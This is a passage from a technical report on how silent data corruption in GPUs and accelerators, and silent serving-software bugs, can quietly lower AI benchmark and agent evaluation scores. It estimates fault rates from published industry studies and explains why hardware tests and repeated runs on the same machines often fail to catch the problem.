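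Errors also depended on the numbers being multiplied. In a 32-bit arithmetic test of three GPUs, two gave wrong results for inputs of every size, while the third failed only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were also tiny (less than 0.001). A GPU like that could corrupt the answers to some questions but not others.

The usual monitoring did not reveal these errors, because temperatures, clock speeds, memory-error counts and hardware error reports looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. The researchers mention one warning sign: a badly degraded GPU took 50 times as long as normal to do 64-bit multiplications. Otherwise, the only way to find the errors was to check the results.

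A silent error can cause a visible failure later. In one case, a GPU made a mistake while assigning tokens to experts, and the program crashed a few steps later at a correct line of code. Engineers tend to blame the software for such a crash. An evaluator would probably log it as an ordinary infrastructure error and rerun the attempt, leaving the faulty GPU in service.

### What the wrong numbers look like

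In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. Each simulation fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small programs. In about 25,000 cases the program finished with wrong output and no warning. In another 28,000 the program hung or the hardware reported an error.

The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values:

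| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Some other ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.0% |

A computer stores NaN ("not a number") for results such as 0 ÷ 0. Software often checks for NaN and infinity, but that check would miss 99% of these values. The share of zeros may be lower in practice. The simulated memory started out filled with zeros, so a skipped calculation left a zero behind, whereas on a busy server it might leave old data.

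Faults in the GPU's control logic, which determines which calculations happen where, often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the two processors in the simulated chip. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted less, but those units take up most of the chip, so most defects will occur in them.

### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

Most hardware errors don't change the model's answer. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in the instructions a GPU carries out while running a language model. They tested six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, 78% of the flips had no effect on the output. Most of the others caused a crash, typically because the GPU tried to use an invalid memory address. In a separate set of 18,000 trials, only 200 finished with a changed output.

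Models absorb errors in several ways. A small error may vanish when the chip rounds the next result. Normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, shrink large errors. An error that remains at the end of the computation changes the text only if it changes which token the software picks.

Errors in the last layers are more harmful because fewer steps remain to correct them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports a test of this with Phi, a small Microsoft model, on ARC, a set of school science questions. Accuracy was 81.3% to 82.2% when the fault was in one of the first 29 layers, but about 80.3% when it was in one of the last three. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, was the most sensitive part of all six models. In one of them, more than 18% of the errors that affected this layer's results also changed the model's output. For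 normalisation layers, the figure was generally below 2%.

The effect of a flipped bit also depends on how much it changes the number. Computers store such numbers in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the exponent. In bfloat16, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by less than 1%. In Chai and colleagues' 32-bit tests, flips of the top exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of trials, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. Altenbernd and colleagues found that only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on training.

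Permanent defects behave differently from these artificial flips. In the gate-level simulations, exponent bits were the least likely to change, and fewer than 40% of the corrupted values that still looked like ordinary numbers had just one wrong bit. Faults also tended to corrupt many values in a regular pattern. Experiments that flip one random bit therefore overestimate how often a number becomes enormous and underestimate how many numbers can go wrong together. Their results are a rough guide to the damage from a real defect, which could be larger or smaller.

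If the text does change, the answer may become gibberish, or it may be readable but wrong. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a plus sign becomes a minus sign in the second step of a maths solution. Everything after it reads normally, but the final answer is wrong. In most of the paper's tests on maths problems, such subtle errors were more common than gibberish. An evaluator who reads the logs would notice repeated or meaningless words, but would probably take the wrong sign for an ordinary mistake by the model.

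A fault can lower accuracy far more at some tokens than at others. For one maths problem, *Not All Errors Are Equal* injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and 64th tokens. At most steps the model still got the problem right almost every time, but at two of them its accuracy fell by up to 10%. The tokens at those two steps were probably central to the reasoning, such as the numbers in a calculation.

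Real defective machines vary enormously in how many errors they make. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. Only nine of the 15 made errors in the forward pass, the part of training that a model also runs to answer questions. The worst got nearly 3% of the values in its attention calculations wrong, while another got fewer than one in ten billion wrong. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any.

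### Benchmark scores with deliberate faults

Researchers measure how errors affect scores by injecting faults and running a benchmark. *Not All Errors Are Equal* covers three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks. The researchers flipped one bit during each answer, repeated each question ten times with the fault in different places, and always took the most likely token. The table gives the three models' average accuracy when the fault occurred during the first token.

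| Benchmark | No fault | Fault in a calculation | Fault in a stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 43.6% | 43.1% | 43.2% |

On multiple-choice tests, the first token is usually the answer, so a fault in that token does the most harm and later faults do almost none. A fault in a stored weight, one of the numbers that make up the model, affects every token that follows, so it does more damage on tasks with long answers, such as programming.

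In a larger study, Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, mostly into models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, performance fell by 2.28% of its original value, which would take a score of 60% down to 58.6%. The fall was 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tasks where the model writes out an answer.

The largest drop was 13.09%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, when a stored weight contained two wrong bits. This figure probably overstates the danger from silent faults, because common memory protection would report two wrong bits even though it can't repair them. That protection doesn't catch faults in calculations, which did less damage on average.

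It is unclear how well these results apply to the largest current models, and neither study tested agents. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and robustness in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring. Asking a model to reason step by step made it more robust, because it could sometimes recover from a corrupted token. The two studies disagree about mixture-of-experts models. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, such a model was less affected by faulty weights than an ordinary one, because many of the faults fell in experts that weren't used for the question. Sun and colleagues found theirs slightly less robust on multiple-choice tests, because an error can make the model choose the wrong experts.

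Both studies also put exactly one fault into every answer, but a defective GPU might corrupt thousands of values in one answer and none in the next hundred. The results show roughly how much harm a fault does when it happens, but an evaluator also needs to know how many answers faults can affect.

### How far one faulty replica can move a score

Suppose an evaluation has N questions, shared equally among D replicas, and one replica contains a defective accelerator. The faulty replica answers N/D of the questions. If the fault changes the mark on a share c of those answers, it changes cN/D marks in total. Each mark is worth 1/N of the score, so the score moves by at most

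c/D

With eight replicas and c = 10%, the score can move by at most 1.25 percentage points. On a 500-question test, the faulty replica would handle about 62 questions and change the marks on about six of them.

If the load is uneven, the replica's actual share of the answers replaces 1/D. An evaluator who runs an open model on a single replica has D = 1, so the same fault could move the score by the full 10 points. A fault in a pool of experts shared by several copies of a mixture-of-experts model could also move the score by the full 10 points.

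The score reaches this limit only if every changed mark moves in the same direction. Usually some of the damaged answers would have been wrong anyway. If the fault spoils a share h of the replica's answers, the model's healthy score is m, and a spoiled answer is right with probability g, the score falls by

(h/D)(m − g)

Suppose h is 10%, D is 8 and the healthy score is 60%. On a test with open-ended answers, where g is close to zero, the score falls by 0.75 points. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a spoiled answer may still be right a quarter of the time, in which case the score falls by 0.44 points.

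Results were similar in the injection experiments, where one fault in every answer lowered the BoolQ score by 4.2 points. If only one replica in eight were faulty in this way, the overall score would fall by about 0.5 points.

Drops of this size are easy to miss. The agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so a drop of 0.75 points would be indistinguishable from normal variation in a single run. Averaging 36 runs would reduce the standard error to 0.25 points, a third of the drop. The score would then look precise, but the evaluator would have no sign that it was too low.

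### Why agents are more exposed

The c/D limit assumes that each answer comes from one replica. An agent calls the model many times during an attempt, and different replicas may handle the calls. If 50 calls go to eight replicas at random, the chance that at least one reaches the faulty replica is

1 − (7/8)⁵⁰ = 99.9%

On average, about six of the 50 calls go there. Most of those calls may come back undamaged. If the faulty replica damages each call it handles with probability c, the chance that an attempt of n calls contains at least one damaged call is

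1 − (1 − c/D)ⁿ

Some services keep a conversation on the same replica, as Anthropic's routing tends to do. Then only one attempt in D runs on the faulty replica, but all of its calls go there, and the chance is

(1/D)(1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

With eight replicas, the share of attempts that contain damage is as follows.

| Chance of damage to each call on the faulty replica | 1 call per attempt | 50 calls, spread at random | 50 calls, all on one replica |
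|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1.25% | 46.7% | 12.4% |

A fault that could move a question-and-answer score by at most 1.25 points could therefore affect nearly half of an agent's attempts. Keeping each conversation on one replica limits the damage to one in eight attempts, but each attempt on the faulty replica would contain about five damaged calls, and an agent is less likely to recover from five than from one.

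The score should fall by much less than the share of damaged attempts, because an agent that writes a faulty line of code will often see a test fail and fix it. If one damaged call in 20 ruins an attempt, the fault in the bottom row ruins about 3.1% of the attempts whose calls are spread at random, which would lower a 60% score by 1.9 points. One in 20 is an illustrative figure, because none of these fault-injection studies measured how well agents recover from hardware errors.

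At the same rate, the fault would ruin a larger share of attempts on longer tasks, from 0.6% of attempts with 10 calls to 11.8% of attempts with 200. If the harder tasks on a test take more calls, as they often do, the fault will hide a larger share of the successes on those tasks.

### Corruption usually makes a model look weaker

The formula (h/D)(m − g) also shows which way a score will move. If a model's normal answers are right more often than damaged ones, m is larger than g and the score falls. If the model is only guessing, m and g are about equal and the score hardly changes. This fits the injection results for XCOPA, a test that includes languages such as Haitian Creole, on which the models scored close to chance.

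Silent data corruption can raise a score if the model does worse than chance, or if errors happen to steer it away from wrong answers it strongly prefers. TruthfulQA scores rose considerably when Sun and colleagues injected faults into calculations. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, so random errors may sometimes have steered a model away from a wrong answer. Averaged over all types of fault, though, TruthfulQA scores barely changed, and performance on other tests mostly fell.

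This bias is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if a model can complete at least 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model's true success rate is 21%, but each attempt takes about 200 calls, and a hardware fault ruins 11.8% of attempts. The measured rate would be about 18.5%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold despite the fault, it probably has the ability.

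An evaluator who has an upper limit on the share of ruined attempts can allow for the bias. If at most a share s of attempts is ruined, and successes are no more likely to be ruined than failures, the true success rate is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − s. Here, 18.5% divided by 0.882 gives the true rate of 21%. If hard tasks need longer attempts, the evaluator should correct the rates for short and long tasks separately.

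Pass@k is less sensitive to corruption, because one success in k attempts is enough. With ten independent attempts per task, a success rate of 21% gives a 91% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 18.5% gives 87%. Corruption also lowers the measured rate at which a model helps with harmful requests, since a grader will normally mark gibberish as harmless.

### Three software bugs that evaluations missed

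Software can also corrupt answers silently. Three bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025 are examples. One was the error that put Thai characters into English replies. The other two show why ordinary evaluations can miss such faults.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the total, to servers set up for very long inputs. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a test that sends one request per question would have lost at most 0.8 points. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

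More people were affected than these percentages suggest. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. As in the calculation for agents, someone who makes many requests is likely to encounter a rare fault at least once. Some users also had much worse results than others because conversations tended to stay on one server.

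The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It affected the step that picks the next token, where the software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens across many TPUs. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until August 2025, when the engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

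The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem at ByteDance, where detailed monitoring made two defective GPUs produce fewer errors.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random variation.

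A bug like this can affect more of an evaluation than one defective chip can, because it can be present on every server that runs the same software. If it is, adding replicas gives no protection. Such a bug is usually easier to confirm than a defective chip, since engineers can look for it on any of those servers, although Anthropic never managed to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly slower. *Ekka*, an automated debugging system for model-serving software, compares the suspect software with a trusted implementation of the same model to find where the calculations go wrong.

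## Estimating how often silent corruption affects a run

The repetition rule requires p, the chance that one run fails. An evaluator can estimate p for crashes by counting them. Silent corruption produces no visible failures to count, so the evaluator has to use a rate from companies that have checked very large numbers of chips. Some report errors per hour of computing, and others report defective chips per thousand. For a typical evaluation, the estimates of p from these two measures differ about a hundredfold.

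### Counting incidents per hour

The best estimate of the hourly rate comes from Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They built a monitoring system called Aegis and ran it on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). Aegis detected 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or about 5.1 incidents per 10 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days.

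If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of 18 then gives a 95% interval for the rate of 3.0 to 8.1 incidents per 10 million GPU-hours.

With a rate of λ (lambda) incidents per GPU-hour, a run that uses H GPU-hours has at least one incident with probability

1 − e^(−λH)

A run of 1,000 GPU-hours, such as 64 GPUs for about 16 hours, has a 0.05% chance of an incident, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours has about a 5% chance. If 0.05% were the right value of p, a single run would meet the target of δ = 0.001 from the earlier examples, and nobody would need to repeat an evaluation because of silent corruption.

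### Counting defective devices

In 2025, Meta reported that silent data corruption occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. Random bit flips used to affect about one device per million, and the company blames the increase on the density of the circuits in accelerators. If one accelerator in a thousand is defective, the chance that a group of n includes at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

For 64 accelerators, this is 6.2%. For the 320 GPUs that DeepSeek V3 needed for its decode stage, it is 27%.

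Google's figures are similar. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 chips per million in the company's data centres can corrupt data silently. They report rates from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and call these rates a lower bound because their tests don't find every defect. At those rates, a group of 64 chips would have a 2% to 11% chance of including a defective one.

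Much of the experience behind "one in a thousand" comes from CPUs. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, attributes that rate to CPUs at Meta, Google and Alibaba. It reports that AI accelerators and GPUs have the same problem but gives no rate for them. Mitra and colleagues say the problem affects every type of chip.

The two methods give very different results for the same run:

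| Run | GPU-hours | Chance of an incident, from the Aegis rate | Chance of including a defective device, at one per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GPUs for 8 hours | 128 | 0.007% | 1.6% |
| 64 GPUs for 16 hours | 1,024 | 0.05% | 6.2% |
| 320 GPUs for 13 days | 99,840 | 5.0% | 27% |

### Why the two answers differ

The last two columns measure different things. A defective device can work correctly for weeks, so a run can include one and still finish without an error.

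Google's data can be used to estimate one column from the other. Mitra and colleagues added detailed checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators known to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. A chip with that error rate has about a 1.5% chance of making an error in a 16-hour run. Multiplying this by the 6.2% chance that the run includes a defective chip gives roughly 0.09%, fairly close to the 0.05% from Aegis.

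The number of faulty GPUs at ByteDance also suggests that the hourly rate and the device rate could describe the same population of chips. If the deployment had covered the same 10,000 GPUs throughout, it would have lasted almost five months, and 13 faulty GPUs would be 1.3 per thousand. This is only a rough check, because Lei and colleagues don't say how many GPUs they monitored in total.

The agreement with Google's median could still be misleading, because defective chips vary widely in how often they make errors. Suppose nine in ten defective chips make one error per 1,000 hours and the tenth makes one every hour. The median is still one error per 1,000 hours. But the chip that makes an error every hour is almost certain to corrupt a 16-hour run, which raises the average chance across defective chips to 11%. A run on 64 chips then has about a 0.7% chance of corruption, more than ten times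 the estimate from Aegis.

Real chips vary even more than this. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU. Depending on the GPU, the result was wrong in anywhere from one in 100 million replays to all of them. If an evaluator's cluster contains a GPU at the top of that range, p is close to 100%, whatever the industry average.

The device rate also depends on how long defective chips stay in service. Google's figure counts every chip it found defective, including those that worked well at first and those it has since removed. Suppose one chip in a thousand becomes defective at some point in five years and stays in service for three months before anyone notices. Then only one chip in 20,000 is defective and still running at any moment, and the chance that a group of 64 includes one falls from 6.2% to 0.3%. This reduction applies only if the company looks for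 defective chips.

### Earlier figures from Meta and Google

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption. The job used about 21 million GPU-hours, so the rate was 2.8 incidents per 10 million GPU-hours, with a Poisson interval from 1.0 to 6.2.

That rate looks lower than the one from Aegis, but it includes only corruption that interrupted training. Three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance led to an observable failure, such as a loss value of NaN. If Meta's six interruptions were also one sixth of the total, there were about 36 incidents, or 17 per 10 million GPU-hours.

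Visible failures were far more common than silent corruption. At the rate of Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions, a run of 1,000 GPU-hours would have about a 2% chance of being interrupted. Later papers, such as *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this training run, but that figure is the average gap between all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

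*Gemini* (2023), which contains Google's first estimate, says the company could expect silent corruption to affect training "every week or two". It doesn't say how many chips the job used. If the job used 10,000 chips, the rate would be 3 to 6 events per 10 million chip-hours, similar to the rate at ByteDance.

Two years later, Google was replaying any training step that produced suspicious measurements. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. The job ran on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, but the rate per chip-hour depends on the exact number of groups and the length of a step, which Google doesn't give. With two groups and ten-second steps, the rate would be about 30 per 10 million chip-hours, six times the Aegis rate. If the steps took one minute instead, the two rates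 would be about the same.

Other published counts can be mistaken for rates of silent corruption. Wan and colleagues recorded 6,096 "implicit" failures, which gave no clear error message, in three months of training at ByteDance. But 5,506 were jobs that stopped making progress, and 442 were jobs that slowed down. Only 148 involved NaN values, which can come from silent corruption but also from bad data or faulty code. In its largest jobs, the team traced three NaN cases to the infrastructure and one to the user's code.

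### Why an evaluator's own rate may be different

ByteDance ran strict stress tests on every GPU before using it for training, so the worst ones never reached Aegis. An evaluator who rents GPUs may not know whether anyone has tested them, and untested GPUs could have a considerably higher rate of silent corruption.

ByteDance also removed faulty GPUs once it found them, which kept the number of incidents down. On faulty GPUs that kept running, the time between incidents ranged from seconds to days. If the 13 GPUs had stayed in service for another 30 days and each had caused one incident a day, the total would have been 408 instead of 18. The hourly rate from Aegis therefore describes a cluster monitored for faults. Without such monitoring, the same faulty GPUs could cause many more errors.

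Aegis detected 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time if the two halves contained equal numbers of GPU-hours and the incident rate never changed.

Incidents also cluster on particular devices, which makes the Poisson interval too narrow. The calculation treats the 18 incidents as independent, but they came from only 13 GPUs. It therefore uses a variance of 18, when the variance of the total is roughly the sum of the squared counts for each device. If five GPUs had two incidents each and eight had one, that sum is 28. If one GPU had six and the other 12 had one each, it is 48. The interval's width scales with the square root of the variance, so the correct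 interval is about 25% to 63% wider, depending on how the incidents were distributed.

The monitoring was also incomplete. To limit the slowdown to 0.86%, Aegis checked only a sample of some calculations and skipped certain minor operations. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that Aegis didn't cover. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but no offline test could reproduce a fault. If Aegis caught only half of all incidents, the true rate was about 10 per 10 million GPU-hours.

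However, the chance that corruption noticeably changes a score may be much smaller than the chance of an Aegis incident, at least for a device that rarely makes errors. An incident is a wrong number, and most wrong numbers don't change a model's answer. Even when one does, a single wrong answer among 500 rarely changes the score noticeably.

All of these rates also come from training or general testing, whereas an evaluation only runs a finished model (inference). A GPU that fails only in training's backward pass, when the chips calculate how to adjust the model, would never affect an evaluation. But inference uses some kernels that training doesn't, so it could expose faults that training never triggers.

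As of December 2026, no rate of silent corruption appears to be public for a fleet that serves models. Meta warns that silent corruption during inference can affect thousands of users and that operators may be unable to use a cluster until they find the faulty machine, but it doesn't say how often the corruption occurs. NVIDIA's talk *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* calls the effect on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood". Until a company publishes a rate for inference, an evaluator has to use the training figures and allow for a wide margin of error.

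### What hardware tests miss

An evaluator might hope to avoid the problem by testing the accelerators before the run. The usual tests give a chip standard calculations for minutes or hours and check the results. Several teams have measured how many known defective GPUs or machines different methods find:

| Method | Share found | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's EUD diagnostic | 70% | Wan and colleagues |
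| NVIDIA's EUD diagnostic | 30% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Diagnostics from the chip's vendor | 25% (2 of 8) | Lei and colleagues |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPU-Burn, which repeats heavy matrix multiplications | 20% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Hardware Sentinel, which looks for patterns in software crashes | 17.5% | Zheng and colleagues |

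Lei and colleagues think their figure is lower than 70% because the earlier stress tests had already removed the GPUs that diagnostics find easily, leaving mostly faults that diagnostics miss. The 95% interval is also very wide, from 3% to 65%, because there were only eight machines.

Results from one type of chip may not carry over to another. Meta reports that its Hardware Sentinel outperforms test-based methods by 41% in Meta's data centres, but on ByteDance's GPUs it found fewer than one in five defective devices. Zheng and colleagues explain that by the time a GPU's logs show abnormal behaviour, it is too late to detect the corruption.

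Standard tests miss so much because many faults appear only with particular calculations and numbers, and even then may not appear every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU that had already corrupted data, and only one run went wrong. Another GPU failed a memory diagnostic, passed every offline test immediately after a restart, and failed again a month later. An evaluator who tests a suspect machine just after restarting it could easily miss the fault.

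Google sends its most interesting defective chips back to the manufacturer for analysis, and the manufacturer can't reproduce the problem in 36% of cases. Some of the chips in that 36% may be healthy ones that Google removed along with a faulty neighbour. On one widely used type of server, tests just before the machines entered service found only 12% of the machines that Google eventually identified as having defects of any kind. Google found the rest later through further tests, crash reports and checks built into important software.

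The percentages in the table probably overstate how well all of the methods work, because each one is a share of only the defective devices already found. Mitra and colleagues describe several occasions when their tests seemed complete because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, but more testing revealed many others.

Testing GPUs and removing those that fail still lowers the risk. If one GPU in a thousand is defective, a test that finds 70% of the defective ones reduces the chance that a group of 64 includes one from 6.2% to 1.9%. A test that finds 30% reduces it only to 4.4%. The defective GPUs that a test misses are also likely to be the ones with the rarest errors, so the risk to a single run should fall by a larger proportion than these chances do. But finding a fault can take a long time, and in one case Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing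 to identify the faulty machines.

### When no failures turn up

Suppose an evaluator does n runs and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have happened yet. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

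The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a failure, p is probably below 3%. After ten, the approximate limit is 30% and the exact limit is 26%. Showing that p is below 0.05%, the estimate from Aegis for a run of 1,000 GPU-hours, would take about 6,000 runs without a failure.

The rule works for crashes, because an evaluator can see whether a run has crashed. It doesn't work for silent corruption, because "no failures" then means only that nobody noticed any. If the evaluator would notice each failure with probability v, the limit rises to about

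3/(nv)

At ByteDance, one incident in six led to an observable failure. With v = 1/6, 100 apparently clean runs show only that p is below about 18%. If the evaluator cannot detect corruption, v is zero and the runs put no upper limit on p. A thousand ordinary-looking scores would be as likely with a GPU that corrupts every run as with perfect hardware.

Some failures are easier to notice than others, and even this corrected formula does not account for that. The value of v is high for a fault that produces gibberish but may be close to zero for one that occasionally changes a digit, so clean runs are good evidence against the first fault and almost no evidence against the second.

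The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but a hundred runs on the same 64 GPUs test only one set of hardware. If the evaluator could detect every error, those runs would give an upper limit for that cluster's failure rate during that work. They would provide very little evidence about whether another cluster contains a defective GPU, or whether one of these 64 will develop a fault next month.

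Replay makes silent errors visible, so the rule of three applies again, but the number of repetitions can be very large. If the GPU that went wrong in one of 50 training runs has an error rate of 2%, it would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. For a GPU that makes an error in one of every 100 million replays, it would take about 300 million replays, or nine and a half years at one replay per second.

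## Why repeating on the same machines can repeat the error

A defective chip usually stays defective. Lei and colleagues report that all 18 incidents detected by ByteDance's Aegis system were reproducible on the same GPUs. Aegis can also detect one-off errors, such as those caused by cosmic rays, but none of the 18 were one-off errors. If an evaluator repeats a run on the same machines, the same fault can therefore corrupt the repeated run too.

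### Two runs on one cluster

Let d be the chance that a cluster contains a defective device, and q the chance that such a device corrupts a run. Two runs on the same cluster are both corrupt with probability

d × q²

On two separate clusters, the probability is

(d × q)²

If one accelerator in a thousand is defective, a cluster of 64 has a 6.2% chance (d) of containing at least one defective device. If runs on such a cluster are corrupt half the time (q = 50%), two runs are both corrupt 1.6% of the time on the same cluster and 0.1% of the time on separate clusters. The rate is higher on the same cluster because a corrupt first run means the cluster contains a defective device, which raises the second run's chance of corruption from 3.1% to 50%.

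More runs on one cluster don't necessarily make the result more reliable. The table gives the chance that most of the runs are corrupt, in which case taking the median score no longer protects against the corrupt ones.

| Chance that a defective device corrupts a run | 1 run | Most of 9 runs on one cluster | Most of 9 runs on nine clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.12% | below 0.001% |
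| 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% | below 0.001% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 0.003% |

Most defective chips probably corrupt far fewer than half of all runs, so these cases are worse than most. But they are also the cases in which a fault is most likely to affect the result.

Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove an error that affects all of them. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a defective chip lowers the expected score of every run by 2 points. The average approaches 58% as runs are added.

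| Runs on the faulty cluster | 95% interval around the average | Chance that it contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 2.9 points | 73% |
| 4 | ± 1.5 points | 24% |
| 9 | ± 1.0 points | 2% |
| 36 | ± 0.5 points | practically zero |

If the evaluator divides the runs equally among four clusters and one is faulty, the average falls by only half a point. But the chance that at least one cluster is faulty rises from 6.2% to 23%, so dividing the runs makes an error more likely but smaller. It also lets the evaluator compare the clusters with one another.

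### Two cases from ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs on one cluster, all starting from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, rose sharply in the first run and again in the second. Two matching failures would usually suggest a software bug or bad data, but the third and fourth runs were normal, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. The loss then spiked in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. The engineers stopped the training and took the machines offline to confirm that a GPU was defective.

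Six of the ten runs went wrong, so a majority vote would have chosen the corrupt result. The same pattern would be harder to recognise in an evaluation, which has no loss curve. Six of the ten scores might be a little low, and the evaluator could easily mistake that for run-to-run noise.

The engineers also took the changing position of the spikes as a sign of faulty hardware, because a software error usually appears at the same point each time. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since some software errors also move between runs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that made a training kernel's result depend on which of two operations finished first. The bug caused trouble at step 3,081 of one run and around step 1,535 of a later one, and experts had spent five days looking for it without success.

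The other case is a much rarer fault. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small language model, in 50 identical runs on one GPU, and only one run went wrong. If the true failure rate is 2%, 149 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But one failure in 50 is weak evidence about the rate. The 95% confidence interval is 0.05% to 10.6%, so the number of runs needed for a 95% chance could be anywhere from 27 to about 5,900.

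The researchers traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, and the GPU's wrong results took only three forms: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. With only three possible wrong results, two failed calculations will agree at least a third of the time. This makes it less reliable to repeat a computation until two outputs match. If 10% of runs fail, the chance of accepting a wrong output is at most 0.04% when failed runs agree 1% of the time, but at most 1.2% when they agree a third of the time.

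The errors also occurred only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Every run of an evaluation uses the same questions, so many of the same numbers pass through the chip each time. A question that triggers the fault once may trigger it again, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is bad at that question.

### Errors that every machine shares

Using separate clusters doesn't protect against a bug in the software they share. If there is a 1% chance of a bug that spoils every run, all the runs will be wrong at least 1% of the time, whether there are two or a hundred. Von Neumann's voting machines had a similar limit, because extra copies could not correct an error in the part that counted the votes.

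*Ekka* describes a bug in vLLM that reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, by nearly 30% without causing an error message. On a maths problem about a sandwich order, the model correctly calculated that the items cost $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a final answer of $100 instead of $29. This looks like an ordinary mistake, and the developers took months to trace the bug to an error in how the software limited the model's attention to nearby tokens.

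Repeating the calculation on another machine with the same software would give the same wrong answer. Ekka instead compares the suspect software with a separate implementation of the model. Healthy implementations also differ slightly because of rounding, so for each part of the model Ekka calculates the ratio

‖X − Y‖ / ‖Z − Y‖

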